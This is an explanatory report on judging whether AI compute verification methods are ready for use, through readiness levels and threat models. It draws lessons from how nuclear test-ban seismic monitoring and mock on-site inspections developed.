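# What Evidence Should Show That an AI Compute Verification Method Is Ready for Deployment

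## What does it mean for a compute verification method to be ready?

Companies and states train and run AI models on specialised chips, and compute is the processing power those chips supply. Compute verification is the checking of claims about these chips. It includes both gathering evidence that a party is keeping a commitment and judging that evidence. The inspected party is the state or company whose chips, sites or activities are checked, and the verifier is the state, agency or other body that checks them. Several proposals for AI treaties depend on such checks, although Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

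In this field, a claim is the exact statement that a method checks, such as "between 1 and 31 March, this cluster of chips ran only inference." Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, whereas training builds or changes the model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a page by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification prototypes, lists almost the same claim first among its examples.

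A claim about compute use must be worded precisely before any instrument can test it. The wording has to make clear whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of data) would make the claim false. Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify because the model generates many answers and then learns from their grades, so the chips spend much of their time on work that closely resembles inference. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart as they converge.

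Once the parties settle the wording of the rule, the verifier must establish four things, based on the subgoals into which Baker and colleagues divide the general problem. The first is that the declared jobs ran as the operator declared them. The second is that those jobs satisfy the rule, which here means that they were inference. The third is that the declarations account for everything the cluster did, and the fourth is that the operator has no other, hidden chips.

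Completeness is difficult to verify because a log of genuine inference jobs doesn't show what the chips did during the hours missing from it. The usual solution is compute accounting, which compares the total work in the verified records with what the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which signed receipts for a given month cover every job, as well as idle or switched-off chips. How much a gap in the records matters depends on the size of the site. A cluster of 1,000 chips offers 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If good records cover 97 per cent of them, the remaining 21,600 chip-hours could keep 30 chips busy on other work all month, which is probably too little to matter. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 3 per cent is equivalent to 3,000 chips, which may matter a great deal. A testable claim therefore has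 to state how much undeclared training would count as a breach.

Measuring a known cluster cannot reveal chips hidden elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more. Still, a verifier could have excellent evidence about one cluster and know very little about chips elsewhere in the country.

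Even for the known cluster, the evidence is probabilistic. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames the question as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the facility runs its declared workload, and the alternative is that it replaces inference with a training run. The method's detection probability is the chance that it catches a violation of a stated size, and its false alarm rate is how often it flags a compliant party. Either figure is close to useless without the other, since a method that always raises an alarm would catch every violation.

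### The families of method

The oldest approach is on-site inspection, where inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips against an inventory and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there. A registry can extend the inventory back to the factory by giving every chip an identity and recording each transfer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could start immediately if states granted access. Inspections take a lot of labour, though, and each visit shows only what is at the site that day.

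Location verification checks where a chip is without a site visit. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a ten-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light, so the true distance is usually much shorter. The reply is only as trustworthy as the secret key that signs it, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

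One option for verifying compute is attestation, a signed report from hardware about its identity, software or state. Some recent AI chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a computation and can attest to what runs there. In principle, such a chip could report that it had loaded an approved inference program and nothing else.

Other methods use measurements taken outside the chip. In large-scale training, many machines exchange updates continually, while each machine serving inference requests can mostly work alone, so training and inference produce different patterns of network traffic and power draw. A network tap, a device that observes data passing between machines, can also capture the content of that data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which taps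 on the wires in and out of a data centre compute short digital fingerprints of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it for checking in a secure facility.

Verifiers often check declared work by recomputation, which means re-running a sample of it and seeing whether the results match. Matching results are good evidence that the declared jobs were real, but they don't show whether the operator left other jobs off the list. Recomputation also requires a place to run the jobs that both sides trust.

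In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort verification approaches into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based types and observe that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Engineers have a standard way to rate maturity numerically.

### The TRL scale

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from 1 to 9. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974 with seven levels, and formal definitions followed in 1989. The Department of Defense began using readiness assessments in the 1990s. The nine levels below are paraphrased from an appendix to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical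 monitor that uses power draw to distinguish training from inference.

| TRL | What exists | The imaginary power monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reported basic principle | Training and inference draw power differently |
| 2 | A concept or application | A design for a monitor that uses the difference |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Software separates the two in recorded data |
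| 4 | Components that work in the laboratory | Sensor and software each work on a bench |
| 5 | Validation at laboratory scale | The monitor works on one laboratory server |
| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype in a relevant environment | It reads one rack in a working data centre |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype in a relevant environment | It covers a whole hall |
| 8 | A complete, tested system | The finished product passes its tests on site |
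| 9 | A system in operation | Operators use it every day |

Each higher technology readiness level (TRL) requires a more realistic test, with the technology closer to its final form, better integrated with the rest of the system, and in conditions more like those of actual use. Writers on AI governance have borrowed this scale. Ansari groups its nine levels into four grades, from "currently deployable" (TRL 7 to 9) down to "speculative" (TRL 1).

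The scale has limits. GAO notes that a readiness assessment does not eliminate technology risk. It can identify a gap, such as missing performance data, but measuring the resulting risk takes a separate exercise. The guide also lists scales for integration and for whole systems, because a system can be immature even when its parts are mature.

A technology readiness level (TRL) measures whether a device works in its environment, which most engineers take to mean heat, dust, vibration and careless users. But a verification device sits in a building whose owner may want it to fail, and even an honest owner has reason to fear what it reveals. An ordinary electricity meter is clearly at TRL 9, the highest level, but its readings might be very weak evidence that a cluster did no training if the operator can shape the cluster's power draw.

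Ansari rates software that recognises AI training from power, network and chip activity as currently deployable where the operator cooperates, but only "near-term" where the operator tries to fool it, because nobody had tested it systematically against deliberate evasion. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion paper on mechanisms that govern models in use, a second rater from outside the field checked seven of the twenty ratings. The paper describes the rating exercise as a judgement of technology readiness, separate from any judgement about governance.

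TRLs can account for opponents. Armies use them for weapons, and an assessor can include cheating in the "relevant environment", which would improve most ratings of verification tools. But a verification tool, unlike a missile, has to work on the other side's premises and with its prior approval. Arms control specialists have found it more natural to start from the intended use. *A Technology Assessment Methodology for Arms Control* (Laurie, Schofield and colleagues, 2023), by a British and Swedish team, presents a method for evaluating technologies within an arms control scenario and applies it to several candidates, including high-purity germanium radiation detectors, in specific use cases.

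### Four questions inside "ready"

A verifier, a legislator and a data centre owner can mean different things when they ask whether a method is ready. They could be asking at least four questions: whether the method measures what the claim is about, whether it withstands cheating, whether the inspected party will accept it, and whether ordinary staff can run it at scale.

Whether a method is ready depends on the claim it is meant to verify. Power metering is good evidence that a site drew less than ten megawatts. By itself, it is poor evidence that the site did no training, because, as Ansari points out, climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can produce similar readings. Amodo likewise distinguishes tools that serve several claims from tools tied to a single one. Coverage matters as much as accuracy. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small prototype that monitors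 traffic between machines. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, they require any report from such monitoring to establish that it covers every link and that nobody has altered the figures.

A method can be called secure only against a stated threat model, which specifies who might cheat and with what resources and access. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms avoiding costs, well-resourced groups outside government, and nation states with specialised laboratories. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, a government working with all its domestic companies. Cankaya argues that this case may be manageable because a state that wants to stay inside an agreement must keep its cheating secret. The state is deterred when the chance of detection times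 the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain, or *p* × *C* > *G*, so security need not be perfect. However, Cankaya concedes that a state can rehearse an attack privately on a copy of the equipment and use it only once it works reliably. The main way to find such weaknesses is to have a red team try to defeat the system before real opponents do. The verifier also needs inspector authentication, which is assurance that the equipment on site is genuine and its reports are accurate.

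The owner needs to know whether the device could expose its secrets. A device that can see enough to catch a cheat may see enough to steal a model, and Cankaya's worst case includes a verifier who installed it for that purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and adds that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can leak strategic information. In nuclear arms control, host certification is the inspected party's assurance that equipment will not reveal its secrets or cause harm. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret but shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Both conflict with authentication, because the inspector wants to examine the inside of the equipment and the host wants to prevent that.

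A method must also be practical to run day to day with ordinary staff. Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost under 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1 per cent, and expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, which rules out checking by hand. Even a small error rate creates a lot of work. A method with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, applied monthly to 200 honest sites, will wrongly flag about two of them every month, and somebody has to establish each time whether the cause was a fault or fraud. Staff also have to keep up with changes in AI. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, chemical weapons inspectors can still largely use protocols from 1997, whereas AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months, so inspection protocols would need continuous revision.

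Laboratory work can address much of the first question but very little of the fourth. To address the fourth, people run a pilot (a small installation of a whole system on working equipment), a field exercise (a rehearsal of an inspection or monitoring task under realistic conditions), or a period of provisional operation, in which the system runs for real before its results are legally binding.

### Three uses with different demands

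How good a method's answers must be depends on who relies on them. Courts, search powers and fines back a domestic mandate on companies, so the method need not supply all the proof. Ansari rates the usage records that cloud providers already keep for billing as a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for a treaty. The likely cheater under a domestic mandate is a firm trying to save money, and much existing security technology is adequate against that. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, judges confidential computing, the commercial technology built on trusted execution environments, "probably good enough" for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. False alarms matter more under domestic regulation because a company can challenge the evidence in court.

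Allied governments mostly do not expect one another to cheat. They worry instead about smugglers, resellers and shell companies on an ally's territory, a threat close to Ansari's middle tier. Shared intelligence can help detect some of what the instruments miss. Getting consent is harder, because an ally may trust the verifier's motives and still refuse to let a foreign agency monitor or switch off its national computing infrastructure.

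These questions are hardest to answer between rival states. Harack would not rely on current confidential computing against a serious attempt by the United States or China to defeat it, because its designers did not intend it to withstand such powerful states. Experts disagree widely about whether and how soon hardware good enough for this use could be built. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, classes rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states implemented them today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. These are forecasts, mostly by people who work on verification and want it to succeed, and the range of estimates is a better guide than any single figure.

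Evidence that a method is ready for one case does not automatically show that it is ready for a more demanding one. A successful pilot inside a cooperative company is decent evidence about measurement and staffing in all three cases, but almost none about how the method would perform against a hostile state. Access can make up part of the difference. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for immature technology. A treaty that let inspectors stay on site could rely on chip counts, cameras and guarded doors, while one that kept them out would depend on tamper-resistant attestation, which Ansari still places at the research stage.

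## How did remote monitoring of nuclear tests become a working system?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of stations records signals that could reveal one. The network took about forty years to go from proposal to regular operation, and the scientists who built it published much of what went wrong.

Underground tests were the hardest to monitor. An explosion in the air or at sea spreads radioactive debris, sound and radio waves, but a deep underground one may leave only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce. A monitoring system therefore has to detect faint vibrations, locate their source and tell bombs from earthquakes.

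### From one explosion to a research programme

At first, the evidence came from a single test. In September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device in Nevada and the first underground explosion to keep all its radioactive products below the surface. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of chemical explosive.) The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had detected the signal. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of one record from Alaska. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the seismologists involved, shows that this evidence was also weak, since the Alaskan record contained numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours.

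Experts from eight countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, met in Geneva in July 1958 to study whether a test ban could be verified. They discussed a network of 170 to 180 "control posts", each with about ten seismometers. They estimated that the network would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and that inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviet side expected about 20 such cases a year and the American side about 100. The experts also foresaw that a country could cheat by hiding an explosion in the wake of a nearby earthquake (Ringdal 1987).

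Nobody built the control posts. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the two governments could not agree on the number of inspections. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions.

By then the United States was already funding work to get better evidence through Vela Uniform, a seismic research programme under the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency that had spent about $450 million by 1970. The programme set up 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries, and their records showed that single stations would not be enough. It turned to arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over an area and wired to one centre. A computer shifts each recording by a small delay and adds the recordings together, so that a wave from one direction is reinforced while the background noise partly cancels. If the noise at each sensor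 is independent, adding *N* recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √*N*.

In 1968 Norway agreed to host one of these arrays, which the Americans wanted there because the local geology suited recording Soviet tests. It had 132 short-period sensors, so the gain was at best about 11.5-fold. Each unit of magnitude means ten times the amplitude, so the array could in principle detect events about one unit smaller than a single sensor could. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that a comparison made after the Cold War found every test on the American and Soviet lists in the Norwegian records. Few verification methods have faced such a check, because it requires the other side's secret list.

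### Three rehearsals of a global network

A few countries had good instruments, but there was no international system. Experts had been meeting in Geneva on and off for years, and after a meeting in 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce one. They proposed a standing group, which led the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, when there was little or no political appetite for a full test ban. Dahlman, who later chaired the group, concluded that scientists can do the preparatory work before political negotiations begin (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification*, 2019).

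The group ran three worldwide technical tests, with natural earthquakes supplying most of the signals.

| Test | Countries | Stations | Data centres | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 37 | 75 | 3 | Exchange daily measurements taken from seismograms |
| April to June 1991 | 34 | 60 | 4 | Exchange the recordings themselves as well |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Over 50 | 58 primary and 93 auxiliary planned | 1 | Run a prototype of the permanent system |

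#### 1984: lost messages and three different answers

Small trials in 1980 and 1981 had shown that the telecommunications network used by the world's weather services could carry seismic messages. In the 1984 test, analysts at each station measured the arrival time and strength of every signal and sent the figures over that network to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Each centre worked out which signals came from the same event and published a list of events.

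The Conference on Disarmament (1986), the Geneva body that the group reported to, received a short summary calling the test "very successful" overall. The detailed account in the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) is much less favourable. About a quarter of the data from participating stations never reached any centre. The centres received 89 per cent of the data from northern hemisphere stations but only 44 per cent from southern ones, and the overall figure did not improve as the test went on. A planned fourth centre in Lima never became fully operational, partly because the lines to Peru could not carry the traffic. The group also realised that a properly spread network would probably have lost more data, because most of the stations were in regions with good circuits.

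Nearly half of the messages that arrived contained some irregularity, and staff spent hours correcting them by hand. One message arrived 24 times.

Even with the data in hand, the centres disagreed about which events had occurred. In the 49 days of the main phase, Moscow listed 415 events, Stockholm 761 and Washington 757. They had not received identical data, and they used different rules for deciding when signals counted as an event. Moscow's method also needed more stations to give a stable answer. Only 47 per cent of Stockholm's events appeared in Moscow's list, though that figure rose to 69 per cent when the centres began comparing drafts in the last two weeks. Under a treaty, such differences would let a government choose whichever list suited it.

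The test also showed that the lists gave little information about what caused an event. Depth is a useful clue, since nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, but for as many as 75 per cent of events the error in the estimated depth was larger than the depth itself. Another clue is the strength of the waves that travel along the surface compared with those that pass through the Earth's interior. That comparison was possible at Stockholm for at most 20 per cent of events above magnitude 4.5.

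As remedies, the group wanted at least six weeks of preparation instead of two, and weekly status reports from every country, a practice the test coordinator had improvised and found very effective. It also asked for digital seismographs and better links from each country to the weather network. The larger design change was to exchange waveforms, the full recordings of ground motion, so that the centres could examine the signals themselves.

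#### 1991: better plumbing, same disagreement

The group prepared for the second test in phases, starting with short trials. A communications trial in late 1990 helped it solve practical problems. The full-scale run then covered 42 consecutive days of data, with a fourth centre in Canberra and fast links between all four.

The Conference on Disarmament (1991) published preliminary results that August. Fewer than 2 per cent of 36,000 messages contained format errors, a large improvement on 1984 even if the two tests counted errors slightly differently. Access to the waveforms considerably improved the lists of events, and analysts found several hundred signals that the stations had not reported. But about 20 per cent of the detections arrived after the deadline. The final bulletins generally appeared a day or two behind a seven-day schedule, and a few were more than two weeks late.

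The four centres still did not agree. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the system recorded many European quarry blasts and far fewer events elsewhere. Some larger earthquakes appeared well away from the plate boundaries where they should have been, which suggested location errors.

Fifteen years after its foundation, the group had shown that a world network could collect and process data. It had not yet addressed the identification of sources, which it described as "of crucial importance" to states checking compliance, so it was still unclear how well the results would distinguish a bomb from an earthquake.

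For its next design, the group replaced the several equal centres with a single one. It also divided the stations into a primary network, which sends data to the centre continuously, and an auxiliary network, which supplies recordings on request.

#### 1995: a test that turned into the real thing

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994, and the conference instructed its negotiators to take the group's work into account. Supplying the negotiators with timely technical information therefore became as important to the third test as trying out the new design, according to *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996). The test's planners also drafted a recommendation on which auxiliary stations the treaty should name.

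The prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, started continuous operation on 1 January 1995 with seismic data alone. Hydroacoustic sensors (for sound in the oceans), infrasound sensors (for very low-pitched sound in the air) and radionuclide detectors (for radioactive particles and gases) came later. That order reflected the evidence for each technology. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four and gave much of the credit to the group. The treaty also included the other three, although they had not been through a comparable series of worldwide tests.

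The centre's reviewed bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events. Seismologists could compare them with the catalogues of established earthquake agencies to estimate how many events the system missed and how far it misplaced those it detected. Location remained a weak point. A table of average travel times misplaces some events because seismic waves travel at different speeds through different regions. These errors matter because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 18 km. Experts met every year for five years to improve the travel times region by region. *Seismic Event Location Calibration* (Ringdal, 2001) describes the third meeting, which 65 specialists from 14 countries attended.

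The United Nations adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, about twenty months into the test, so the diplomats had a running system to look at but did not wait for the final results. The treaty's network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to the 58 and 93 planned for the test. North and Stead report that a permanent data centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000. It went on to use software from the prototype.

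### The Joint Verification Experiment

While the scientific group rehearsed a global system, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over the narrower question of whether Soviet tests stayed within the 150-kiloton limit that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set for underground tests. Both countries said they would observe the treaty, but neither had ratified it, and some American officials suspected that Soviet tests were over the limit.

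Part of the problem was calibrating the formula that seismologists use to estimate an explosion's yield *Y* from its magnitude *m*. The formula has the form *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, in which *a* depends on the rock at the test site and beneath it. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that the United States had published enough yields from Nevada to establish the relationship there. Soviet explosions at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, produced stronger waves for the same yield because the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the energy. For example, if *a* differs by 0.3 and *b* is 0.75, using the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal 150-kiloton test looks like one of about 375 kilotons. After seismologists corrected for the bias, their estimates for the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 were close to 150 kilotons.

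The dispute was also political. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, critics of seismology held that distant stations could not estimate yields accurately enough. The American alternative, CORRTEX, required access to the other side's test site. It uses a cable in a hole close to the explosion. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in the seismic estimates and treated it as a fatal flaw.

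In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva and proposed trying both methods on the same explosions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the plan, which the two foreign ministers signed in 1988. The Americans would explode one nuclear device in Nevada and the Soviets one at Semipalatinsk, and each side would take its own measurements at both. The explosions took place in August and September 1988. Public estimates put the Soviet one at roughly 115 kilotons, and the American on-site figure differed from the seismic figure from distant stations by only a few per cent.

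The experiment covered only two explosions, and it did not test how either method would cope with cheating, because neither host was trying to deceive anybody. It did supply a known yield at the Soviet site, which the formula had lacked. That one yield could improve estimates for many older tests, because distant stations had already recorded them. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed the explosions that earthquake agencies had listed at one part of the Semipalatinsk site as far back as 1965.

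New verification protocols in 1990 kept both approaches, with seismic monitoring for every test planned to exceed 50 kilotons and a right to measure on site. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes this to the success of the joint experiment. That explanation is probably right but incomplete, since the experiment was possible only because relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev.

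### Certification and provisional operation

The 1996 treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and some still have not. A preparatory commission in Vienna already operates the treaty's monitoring network provisionally, and governments use the network's data and bulletins.

Each installed station goes through a testing phase, and the commission certifies it only if it meets both the technical specifications and the criteria for performance in operation. The Norwegian array was the first to be certified, in 2000. Certification can also lapse in practice, because the commission reviews a station's status again if its operator replaces equipment in a way that significantly affects what the station can detect or how good its data are. It did so for eleven facilities in 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

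At the end of that year the network had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Another eight were complete but uncertified, and work on thirteen had not started, nearly three decades after the treaty. Staff maintained or gave technical support to more than 130 stations in 2025 and handled 381 equipment shipments. The organisation warns that it cannot keep using equipment past its useful life. Only 42 of the 89 host states have a formal agreement in force that covers matters such as customs duties, and a spare part held up at a border can keep a station out of operation. A six-week test would reveal hardly any of these delays and maintenance demands.

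Provisional operation has also shown how the system handles events other than nuclear explosions. According to a recollection in the CTBTO anniversary book, staff could locate nuclear explosions early on, and soon afterwards could also explain why a particular event was not one. The treaty leaves it to member states to decide whether anyone has broken the rules. Norway's parliament told its national experts to work as if the treaty were already in force, so they have been advising their government on suspicious events since 1999. Mock on-site inspections have separately tested the other half of the treaty's verification system.

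### North Korea's tests

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the monitoring network detected all six. These tests are better evidence than a planned exercise because the network's engineers had no say in their timing, size or location.

The first test, in October 2006, was the hardest to detect. It measured about magnitude 4.1, and most estimates put it below one kiloton. In 1969 a study by seismologists from ten countries had judged explosions of that size difficult to detect, and the 1958 proposal had aimed to detect explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Even so, 22 of the network's seismic stations recorded the test, although the network was still well short of complete. The May 2009 test measured about 4.5 and was recorded at 61 seismic stations, and the February 2013 test measured about 4.9 and was recorded at 94. The last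 and largest, in September 2017, measured about 6.1. The explosions and the network both grew over this period, so the station counts alone can't show how much of the increase came from each.

Seismic data alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear rather than chemical. Radioactive xenon can, if the geology lets it leak out and the wind carries it to a detector. Seismic stations detected North Korea's tests in both 2006 and 2009. A station in Canada also picked up xenon consistent with the 2006 test, but the network found none after the 2009 test, which was larger.

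Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who spent their careers on this work, take the detection of North Korea's six tests as confirmation that the treaty's verification provisions are adequate (*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). The tests are strong evidence that the network detects an unconcealed explosion of about a kiloton in that region, but much weaker evidence that it would detect one a state was trying to hide. North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to believe in them. It used a single site and made no known effort to muffle the signal, for example by firing the device in a large cavity.

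### What made this case easier

Seismic waves from nuclear explosions cross borders, so the United States could study Soviet tests from Norway for decades without Moscow's permission. The method became reliable before the Soviet Union had agreed to anything, and only the dispute over exact yields required access to its territory. Most tools for checking AI compute, such as network taps and attestation, need the owner's cooperation from the first day of testing, though a few, such as satellite searches for large data centres, do not.

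Earthquakes were the other great advantage. The third test's bulletins listed 99,212 events, about 53 a day, and each one tested the stations, the communications and the analysts. Independent agencies were cataloguing many of the same events, which exposed errors. Data centres also produce a steady stream of ordinary work that could serve as a background for power or traffic monitors, but it belongs to the companies, and nobody outside keeps a catalogue to compare the results with.

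The seismologists also had twenty years between the group's founding and the treaty, which gave them time to apply what they learned from the failures of 1984 to the 1991 test. Their old results stayed useful because an explosion in 2017 produced the same kinds of waves as one in 1957. AI changes so quickly that a compute monitor may need new trials for each generation of chips, much as a seismic station needs a new review when its equipment changes.

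## What do field trials and mock inspections show that laboratory tests cannot?

The seismic network could be tested on a steady supply of earthquakes, but on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty has had no comparable test. Member states can request an inspection after a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force, which it is not, so nobody has carried out a real one. Almost all the evidence on whether inspections would work comes from mock ones.

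The treaty gives its Executive Council 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and at least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour. Inspectors must reach the country within six days. A team of up to 40 then has up to 130 days to search the permitted 1,000 square kilometres, starting with the least intrusive techniques. Speed matters because the best evidence decays. Half of any radioactive xenon-133 disappears every 5.24 days, so only about 2 per cent remains after a month.

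A laboratory test can establish the smallest amount of xenon a detector can register, but not whether forty people who have never worked together will take the detector to the right hillside, or whether the host will let them go there.

### How organisers build a mock inspection

Each exercise begins with a secret. A small group invents two countries and decides what really happened in one of them, and the inspectors have to find out. The group behind the 2014 exercise in Jordan came from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, and some of its members had worked on real nuclear tests. They studied 150 possible locations, according to Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*

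The organisers then prepare the evidence. They place some of it in the landscape, such as a new concrete lid on an old borehole, and introduce the rest, called injects, as the story unfolds. In the rehearsals for Jordan, the injects included a press conference and an ambush by journalists.

In Jordan, five groups wore different colours: inspectors, players of the inspected state, managers, evaluators and a control team. The inspected state's players defend their government's position and protect its secrets. The control team knows the answer and intervenes when play drifts outside the scenario. Otherwise the organisers allow "free play", in which participants make and act on their own decisions. The control team therefore can't follow a fixed script and has to guess in advance how the players will respond to each event or piece of information it introduces.

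The evaluators observe without taking part. Before the Jordan exercise, they drew up four main questions, covering progress made, current readiness, remaining gaps in capability and training, and the value of the exercises as a test. Sweeney (2013) notes in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* that they still had to define words such as "timely" and "effective" and choose a scoring system. If evaluators define such words only after an exercise, they can count almost any result as a success.

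The evaluators of mock inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty are not fully independent. The 2008 evaluation team included both outside experts and staff of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. John Walker, the British expert who led the team playing the inspected state that year, headed the evaluation in 2014. Evaluators report to the treaty's member states, so most public accounts come from journalists, invited observers and the CTBTO itself, and few of them are hostile to the treaty.

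### Kazakhstan, 2008

The first integrated field exercise, which combined nearly all the parts of an inspection, took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet nuclear test site. In the scenario, a magnitude 4.05 tremor shook the fictional country of Arcania on 22 August. Arcania said it was an earthquake, but its neighbour Fiducia demanded an inspection. About 200 participants and observers travelled to the site with 50 tonnes of equipment.

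Ordinary equipment caused some of the worst trouble. *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, in Arms Control Today, reports that modern computer-controlled generators could not handle impurities in the local diesel and left the camp without power, while rugged Kazakh generators ran without difficulty. Storms delayed the first flights over the area by several days. Johnson (2008), in *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, describes the inspected state's equipment specialist finding one broken seal after another on the containers. In a real inspection, a host could reject the equipment because of broken seals.

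The measuring instruments did better. Inspectors set out 28 small groups of seismometers to listen for aftershocks, and these detected and located several blasts, each equivalent to only some kilograms of dynamite, that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the area. These detections are probably the best technical evidence from the exercise, because the organisers hadn't planned the blasts. The site also held about 30 boreholes from real underground tests, and the instruments could still detect the disturbed ground more than twenty years later.

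The sharpest arguments were over access. Arcania declared one zone off-limits because of unexploded ammunition. It later opened the zone except for a two-by-two-kilometre square, a closure the treaty allows, but it also restricted movement around the square. The chief inspector, Wang Jun, said the treaty did not allow that restriction and announced that the team would pack up and leave. The two sides settled on an extra flight over the square with radiation sensors. Johnson reports in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (2008) that the Arcanians had banned cameras and binoculars on earlier flights over the no-fly zone and had even discussed covering the helicopter's windows.

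These disputes tested the rules as much as the people. By 2005 diplomats had written a draft inspection manual of 766 pages, and for the exercise they agreed on a test version of 174. Using it in the field showed that the text left it unclear whether the inspected state could comment on the inspectors' progress report before it went to Vienna, and how much data the team had to delete if it accidentally recorded something outside its mandate. Some states wanted to ban satellite navigation to protect sensitive locations, but inspectors used it throughout without a problem, which suggested that the ban was unnecessary.

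The inspectors spotted most of the dozen or so suspicious features in the area, including a scraped patch of ground and an orange trailer, but couldn't work out which features belonged together. They declined to rule out any part of the area in their progress report. In the end they found no evidence of an explosion, which was correct because the tremor had been an earthquake. It had struck while Arcania was secretly preparing a nuclear test.

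### The build-up exercises

Before holding another full exercise, the CTBTO divided an inspection into phases and rehearsed them separately, starting with the launch phase in April 2012.

The launch exercise was mostly office work near Vienna, and it exposed faults that instrument tests would not find. Staff struggled to produce the equipment list because the inventory database wasn't fully working. Several teams shared responsibility for logistics, so each could assume that another was handling an urgent task. The roster of inspectors lacked details that staff needed for visas. The planners and the first inspectors worked apart, and one participant proposed that they at least sit in the same room.

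The second exercise, in September 2012, covered arrival, setting up the base and departure. More than ninety people took part, with 65 tonnes of equipment and 17 tents. It showed that staff had corrected a fault in the equipment list that the first exercise had exposed. Sweeney reported that health and safety and the checking of equipment at the base still needed more work. Staff prioritised the lessons partly by whether they could and should act on them before the full exercise in Jordan. The plan left about 18 months for corrections between the third exercise, in mid-2013, and the full one. An organisation that schedules its final demonstration soon after its first trial will not have time for such corrections.

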